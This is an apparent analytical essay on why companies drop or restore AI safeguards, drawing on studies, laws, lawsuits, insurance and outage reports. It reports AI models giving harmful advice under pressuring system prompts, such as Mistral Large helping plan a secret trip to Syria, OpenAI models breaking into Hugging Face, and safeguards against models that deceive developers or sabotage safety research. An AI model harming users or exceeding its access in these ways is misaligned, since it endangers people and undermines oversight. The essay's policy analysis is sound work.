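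Claude Opus 4.5 was both the judge and the top-scoring model, which raises the concern that it favored Claude models. Petrova and Burden had GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro score 450 conversations from related scenarios, and both rated Claude models above the others by about as much as Claude did. Human scores for 100 conversations also agreed closely with the judge's. These checks make favoritism in the scoring unlikely, but a Claude model also played the user, and it may have been worse at drawing mistakes out of another Claude model than out of other companies' models.

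The reported total is also hard to reconcile with the rates in the table. Running each scenario once with each model would give 256 conversations under the most extreme instructions, and at those rates about 56 would be catastrophic. The paper reports more than 350 catastrophic conversations overall, even though milder instructions led to less harm. Petrova and Burden may have run the scenarios several times, or the table may cover more than the most extreme instructions. The ranking of the models is therefore more trustworthy than the exact percentages.

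Simulated scenarios have other limits. Few real companies would tell a model that revenue is the only metric, if only because of the legal risk. The conversations were all in English, and by late 2026 newer models had replaced several of those tested. Some failures also occurred without pressure. Mistral Large helped a 19-year-old plan a secret trip to Syria under neutral instructions that told it to put customers' safety first. The study shows that instructions that pressure a model can cause failures, but not how often businesses write such instructions or how many people they harm.

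A business under pressure to show a return can easily disable a safeguard by adding a sentence to the system prompt. It doesn't have to dismiss a reviewer or ask the laboratory to remove anything. The laboratory's training is still in the model, and the system card still accurately describes how the model behaves without that sentence.

Filters like those on Fable 5 are harder to weaken this way because they run separately from the model. But they screen for weapons, hacking and copying, not misleading sales pitches. The results for Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 suggest that training can make a model resist such instructions. Laboratories may have mixed feelings about providing that resistance, since the business that writes the instructions pays them and the person who gets the bad advice often doesn't.

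The insurer could use the same method on its letters by telling the model not to mention a customer's right to appeal unless the customer asks. The clerk who checks the letters for errors would find none, because every sentence is true, and the insurer would pay out on fewer appeals that quarter.

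## What keeps safeguards in place or brings them back

The insurer might mention the right to appeal in its letters again if a regulator required it, a customer sued, a large client threatened to leave or a newspaper ran the story. Law, liability, customer demand and visible failure can lead a manager to keep a safeguard that looks too expensive or restore one the company has dropped.

The clerk's check on outgoing letters shows how strong a force must be to keep a safeguard in place. The check costs $3 a letter, but a manager whose unit pays three-quarters of the losses from errors, and who sees half of those losses within six months, values it at $2.10 a letter. Over the 120,000 letters in a six-month window, the check seems to lose the unit $108,000. To keep the check in place, something has to make dropping it cost the unit more than $108,000 within those six months.

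### Regulation as a reason to pay

Deng and colleagues reviewed 161 studies of responsible-AI work and found that practitioners saw four ways to win more support from their leaders. Better tools could make the work easier. Practitioners could also argue that safeguards protect long-term profit and reputation, that customers want them, or that the law requires them or soon will.

A manager has more reason to run a check when easier tools reduce the work involved. The check may also bring a benefit within six months if a sale depends on it or if it avoids a fine. Concern for reputation gives a manager in a hurry less reason to run it, because reputation can take years to suffer. Several studies also warned that companies that justify safeguards only by profit tend to choose ones that look good but do not address the underlying harm.

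Practitioners often cited legal risk to argue that their companies needed safeguards to do business. This argument was most persuasive at companies with established legal and compliance departments. Privacy ranked first in all four surveys that asked practitioners to compare responsible-AI concerns, which Deng and colleagues attribute to existing privacy laws. Companies that expected regulation also wrote policies, set aside money and created specialist jobs before it applied. The evidence is mostly practitioners' own accounts of what persuaded their leaders.

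### Obeying the law with a thinner check

Suppose a new law requires a person to read every letter. The manager estimates that sending letters unread carries a 15 percent chance of a $1 million fine within six months. But the manager could obey the law by giving the clerk 20 seconds a letter instead of three minutes, and the clerk would then catch 10 percent of serious errors instead of 70 percent.

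| Over six months | Cost of the clerk | Losses avoided, as the manager counts them | Expected fine | Result for the manager | Result for the company, before any fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three minutes a letter | $360,000 | $252,000 | $0 | −$108,000 | +$312,000 |
| 20 seconds a letter | $40,000 | $36,000 | $0 | −$4,000 | +$56,000 |
| No check | $0 | $0 | $150,000 | −$150,000 | $0 |

The threat of a fine is enough to make the company keep the clerk, but not the full three minutes of review. The company does better than it would with no check, but $256,000 worse than it would with a full review.

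Deng and colleagues call this kind of outcome "symbolic compliance". They cite legal research showing that vague laws lead companies to set up procedures, which courts then accept as evidence of care even if nothing else has changed. Edelman documented this in personnel departments after antidiscrimination laws passed, and Waldman later found the same in privacy. Something similar was already happening with AI in finance, healthcare and hiring, where privacy and antidiscrimination laws apply. Companies there often formally required fairness testing but rarely assigned anyone with the expertise to do it.

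A California bill raises the same problem. Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026) explain in *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* that it would forbid employers to discipline or fire anyone solely on the output of an automated system. An employer that relied mainly on such a system would need a person to "corroborate" the result. By mid-September 2026, the legislature had passed the bill, but the governor had not yet signed or vetoed it. A supervisor could corroborate a dismissal by investigating the case for a day or by glancing at a score, and the file would contain a signature either way.

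Regulators could look for signs that reviews are thorough, such as how often reviewers overrule the system. Deng and colleagues recommend that laws make companies justify their trade-offs and show how they acted on the risks they found. Such an account is harder to fake than a completed form, although a company with good lawyers could still write a convincing justification for doing little.

### Europe's postponed rules

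The European Union's AI Act places some of its heaviest duties, including human oversight, on "high-risk" systems, such as those that help employers choose staff or lenders assess credit. These duties were due to apply from August 2, 2026. That June, the EU postponed them to December 2, 2027 for stand-alone systems and August 2, 2028 for those built into products, according to the Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence*. The change took effect on July 27, six days before the original deadline (National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026)).

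Competitiveness was one stated reason. Marilena Raouna, the Cypriot minister who spoke for the Council, called the change a step "towards a more competitive European Union". The EU also had a practical reason, which was that the Act's official technical standards weren't ready. Companies that follow those standards can presume that they comply with the Act. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a guide updated in October 2026, says that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published their first standard for high-risk systems in October 2026.

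The postponement gives a bank manager less reason to prepare now. In February 2026, the duty to supervise a credit model was six months away, so a failure to prepare could have caused trouble within the year. The new date was 22 months away, beyond the period over which most managers are evaluated. European banks welcomed the "breather", Clancy (2026) reports in *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act*. A bank that had prepared on time had spent money that a slower rival still had, so both have a reason to wait when the next deadline approaches.

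The same law made some rules stricter. It banned AI systems that make sexual images of real people without their consent, and it cut the grace period for labeling AI-generated content from six months to three. Lawmakers, like managers, may find it easier to act against visible harm, such as a fake nude image, than against harm whose cause the victim may never learn, such as a loan refused by a faulty model.

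Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, criticizes the postponement from the opposite side, arguing that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the EU delayed the rules without fixing this. If Raposo is right, companies will have the same objections in late 2027, and the EU could postpone the rules again.

### California's law on laboratories' promises

Since SB 53 took effect in January 2026, the California Business and Professions Code has required developers of advanced AI with annual revenue of at least $500 million to write, publish and follow a safety framework. They must also publish a report summarizing their risk assessments by the time they launch a new model. In 2025, Google published its report on Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks after people had started using the model. A delay like that would now probably break the law.

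SB 53 therefore gives legal force to promises that laboratories once made voluntarily, but it doesn't specify how strong those promises must be. A company can change its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days, so it could still legally withdraw a promise to pause, as Anthropic did in February. The law also gives laboratories a reason to promise less, because they are now legally bound by what they promise.

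The law is milder than its supporters first wanted. An analysis for the California Assembly describes it as a "light-touch approach", narrower than an earlier bill that the governor had vetoed. *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that legislators weakened it after lobbying by the technology industry. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, according to the law firm Steptoe. The laboratory in the earlier example, which loses $200 million for each week of delay, would lose that much in about 50 minutes, and the publicity might cost it more than the fine.

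The first dispute over California's new AI safety law arose within weeks. In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it had rated "high" for cybersecurity risk. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused the company of breaking its own framework by failing to put in place the required safeguards against a model that deceives its developers or sabotages safety research.

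OpenAI replied that it needed those safeguards only if the model could also work independently for long periods. It admitted that its framework was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the meaning in the model's safety report. It also admitted it had no definitive way to measure such independence, but said indirect tests and its own experts had found none. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode wrote that the framework's text "doesn't look ambiguous to me". The attorney general's office would not say whether it was investigating.

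SB 53 helped the critics because they could accuse OpenAI of breaking the law, not just a promise. But the dispute was over the meaning of a sentence that OpenAI had written and could rewrite. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, called the alleged violation especially embarrassing because the law requires so little.

Supporters of the law consider its flexibility a strength. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) argues that mandatory transparency is the right place to start because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, says that companies hold much of the technical knowledge, so the law lets them design the safeguards and has public bodies verify their claims. It adds that California still needs to strengthen its capacity for evaluating AI. Without that capacity, a state has to take a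 laboratory's claims on trust. New York and Illinois have passed similar laws.

### Lawsuits

A lawsuit can make a company pay for harm that outsiders would otherwise bear. Suppose again that each serious error costs the insurer's customers $500,000 and the insurer itself $300,000, so the check is worth $2.10 a letter to the insurer. If courts made the insurer repay customers about $129,000, or 26 percent, of their loss from each error, the check would be worth $3 a letter and pay for itself. But a case may take years, and the manager who dropped the check may have been promoted by then.

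The law firm Faegre Drinker (2026) reports that Florida's attorney general sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on June 1, 2026, alleging that they had launched ChatGPT deceptively and disregarded safety warnings.

Claims like Florida's could give executives more reason to act on safety teams' warnings, because a court could hold the company responsible for ignoring them. They could also give executives a reason to prefer that nobody write the warnings down. A company that never tests for a danger has no embarrassing test result to hand over to a court, so liability for ignored warnings works best alongside a legal duty to test.

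### Insurance

Insurance can turn a distant loss into a premium that a company has to pay now, but its effect on safeguards depends on the terms. Suppose an insurer buys cover for its own mistakes from another company, and the policy pays everything above the first $100,000 of each error. If an error costs $800,000, the insurer bears only $100,000 of it.

- If the premium is the same with or without the clerk, the check is worth only 70 cents a letter to the insurer, which should drop it. The insurance has made the safeguard less likely to survive.
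- If the premium depends on the check, both companies can gain. Over six months, the clerk saves the seller of the policy an average of $588,000 in claims. The seller could take $400,000 off the premium in return for the check and still be $188,000 better off. The insurer would gain $124,000 after paying the clerk.
- If the policy excludes errors made by AI, the insurer bears the whole $800,000, and the check is worth $5.60 a letter again.

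Insurance terms probably matter, since Caskey and Ozel found a stronger link between earnings pressure and injuries where premiums depended less on claims. But when AI errors are rare, an insurer can't wait for claims to show which customers are careless, so it has to inspect their checks. If it inspects only the paperwork, it will give the same discount to a customer whose staff spend 20 seconds reading an AI output as to one whose staff spend three minutes.

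### What customers ask for

A customer can act sooner than a court. If a broker who brings the insurer $250,000 of profit every six months will leave unless a person reads the letters, dropping the check costs more than twice the $108,000 the manager hoped to save.

Deng and colleagues found that companies gave higher priority to explaining how their systems reach decisions once customers visibly wanted it. Some leading firms had also written responsible-AI criteria into their rules for buying software. A supplier that wants their business then has to pay for safeguards even if its own executives see no value in them.

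Many companies would struggle to prove that their safeguards worked. The accounting and advisory firm Grant Thornton surveyed 950 senior business leaders in February and March for its *2026 AI Impact Survey Report* (2026). Seventy-eight percent were not strongly confident that their company could pass an independent audit of its AI governance (its rules, checks and lines of responsibility for AI) within 90 days. A buyer who required such an audit might find few suppliers that could pass, unless enough other buyers required it to make passing worthwhile.

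Customers mostly demand protection for themselves. A bank that buys a credit model wants it to predict defaults and satisfy regulators, but an applicant wrongly refused a loan has no contract with the model's supplier. Customers may even want a safeguard weakened when it protects somebody else, as in the complaints about Claude Fable 5's filters.

### Whether better governance raises returns

Executives would have reason to keep safeguards without outside pressure if safeguards made AI more profitable, and Grant Thornton argues that they do. In its survey, 58 percent of organizations that had fully integrated AI reported that it had increased their revenue, compared with 15 percent of those still running pilots. The fully integrated organizations were also more likely to be very confident of passing a governance audit (74 percent, compared with 7 percent). Tom Puthiyamadam, a managing partner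 at the firm, says that leaders who have invested in governance "aren't moving slower".

Such a link is plausible because a company that knows how often its model errs can safely use it for more valuable work, and can cancel a failing project before it wastes another year's budget. McKinsey's high performers also report working on more AI risks than other companies. Grant Thornton has an interest in the conclusion because it sells advice on governance, but the conclusion may still be right.

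The bigger problem is that both surveys show only a correlation. Success could lead to governance, because a company that makes money from AI expands its use, has more at stake and can afford more checks. Company size could also produce both. Suppose there are 100 large companies, of which 80 have strong governance, and 100 small ones, of which 20 do. AI raises revenue at 60 percent of the large companies and 10 percent of the small ones, regardless of their governance. Revenue then rises at 50 of the 100 companies with strong governance and 20 of the 100 without it. Governance seems to multiply the chance of success by 2.5, although it has no effect in this example.

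Grant Thornton surveyed organizations only once, so its groups are made up of different organizations, some of which may never get beyond a pilot. It nevertheless describes the groups as the same organizations at different stages of one journey. It grouped them by how far they had integrated AI, not directly by how good their safeguards were.

Another result from the Grant Thornton survey is ambiguous in a different way. The survey asked leaders to name up to three organizational factors behind AI that underperformed or failed. The most common answers were "governance or compliance barriers" (46 percent), insufficient training (31 percent) and unready data (23 percent), according to the Journal of Accountancy's *AI and governance issues*. Grant Thornton's report calls the governance barriers "failures" and recommends building more governance.

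That answer could refer to a failure or a barrier. One leader might choose it because nobody tested a chatbot before it insulted customers. Another might choose it because a committee delayed a useful model for three months, as happened with the insurer's claims model. The first company needs more checking, and the second may need less, or the same checking done faster. Grant Thornton itself reports that central review bodies are overwhelmed and create bottlenecks "without actually reducing risk".

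Another answer hints that many leaders had obstacles in mind rather than weak governance. Only 11 percent said risk and compliance was the function most in need of attention, which is surprising if nearly half thought weak governance had undermined their projects. They may have thought other functions needed even more attention. Because the 46 percent figure can be read either way, an executive could cite it to justify hiring reviewers or firing them.

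California's randomly chosen safety inspections reduced injuries without detectable harm to business. A similar experiment with AI review would provide better evidence. A company with 40 AI projects could randomly assign half to full review and half to light review, then compare profits and errors after two years.

### Amazon's outages

An accident can do more than a survey to convince executives that a check is worth having. In March 2026, failures on Amazon's website and shopping app left some customers unable to check out, see prices or open their accounts. More than 22,000 users reported one of the problems to an outage tracker, and one outage lasted six hours (Wharton's *Governing AI Agents*).

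*'Proceed with caution'* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that internal documents on the outages obtained by the Financial Times described a "trend of incidents" with a "high blast radius", meaning that a single failure affected a lot at once. The documents listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" as one of several factors. Dave Treadwell, a senior vice president, reportedly wrote that a weekly meeting would help introduce new guardrails. One would require senior engineers to sign off on AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level engineers. The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code* adds that the briefing mentioned new uses of AI for which safeguards were "not yet fully established".

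Amazon gave Fortune a different account, saying that the meeting was a routine review of operations, that only one of the incidents discussed was related to AI, and that none involved AI-written code. It also said that it did not require senior engineers to sign off on such changes. Wharton quotes Amazon's explanation that, in the AI-related incident, an engineer had followed "inaccurate advice that an AI agent inferred from an outdated internal wiki".

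The Decoder and Wharton nevertheless both present the sign-off rule as fact. Amazon might have considered the rule and rejected it, or a manager might have announced something narrower than the newspaper understood. The public accounts don't settle what happened, so the case is weak evidence that an outage brought human review back. It is better evidence that outages make executives examine how their engineers use AI, because even Amazon's account includes a review of what went wrong.

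If Amazon's explanation is right, a rule only for AI-written code would not have covered the incident, because the AI gave advice and a person acted on it. Checks added after an accident often target the cause people first suspected.

The reported rule would also have taken up much of senior engineers' time. Suppose a senior engineer supervises six colleagues who each make ten AI-assisted changes a week. At 15 minutes a change, sign-off takes 15 hours a week. Amazon had cut 16,000 jobs in January and planned to raise capital spending for the year to $200 billion, from $131 billion, so its managers had reason to care about both staff time and the return on AI. Such a rule is easier to adopt in the week after an outage than to defend six months later.

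### Whether restored checks last

Companies don't always restore checks after a failure. *AI code causes real world production outages* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports on a survey of 300 senior engineering leaders at large American and British companies. Eighty-one percent said AI coding tools had contributed to an outage or similar incident at their company in the past six months. Yet respondents said 35 percent of AI-written code reached customers' systems before engineers fully understood it. Some of these companies may have tightened their reviews after an incident, but on average they were still releasing a lot of code their engineers didn't fully understand.

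The survey also suggests thin review may not even make releases faster. Seventy-nine percent of respondents said they released software no faster than before AI, and their engineers spent 16.9 hours a week debugging, compared with 9.8 writing code. Undo, which sells debugging tools, ran the survey and benefits from those answers.

A company can make a restored safeguard harder to remove by asking for a law that requires it. After its models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had lobbied against the year before. It wanted the law to require monitoring of models during training and testing, as well as stronger cybersecurity (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). The law's disclosure and enforcement rules had not covered the break-in, so OpenAI had disclosed it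 voluntarily (The Next Web, *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*). A coalition of state attorneys general was also demanding answers from the company (Pennsylvania Attorney General, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*).

OpenAI had already paid for such safeguards, and keeping them would put it at less of a disadvantage if its rivals had to have them too. Darren Kimura, whose company AI Squared sells AI control systems, told Fortune that the proposal could create a "moat" by raising costs for smaller developers, but that the protections might also be necessary. OpenAI itself had warned in 2025 that young companies often can't absorb the cost of regulation. The proposal could still lead to a good law even if it was self-interested, and a legal duty would remain after people at the company had stopped thinking about the break-in.

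Without such a duty, a restored check can be cut again because its success makes it look unnecessary. Suppose the insurer brings back the clerk after a costly mistake. If the error and catch rates are the same as before, there is about a 70 percent chance that no serious error will reach a customer in the next six months. A new manager who sees only six months without a serious error may conclude that the insurer is paying $360,000 for a check that prevents nothing.

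If the clerk keeps a record of the errors caught, the manager can see what the check is doing. But serious errors are so rare that the clerk has a 43 percent chance of catching none in six months, and an empty record looks like another reason to cut. Mixing letters with known errors into the pile would show every month whether the check still worked, even when the real letters contained no serious errors.
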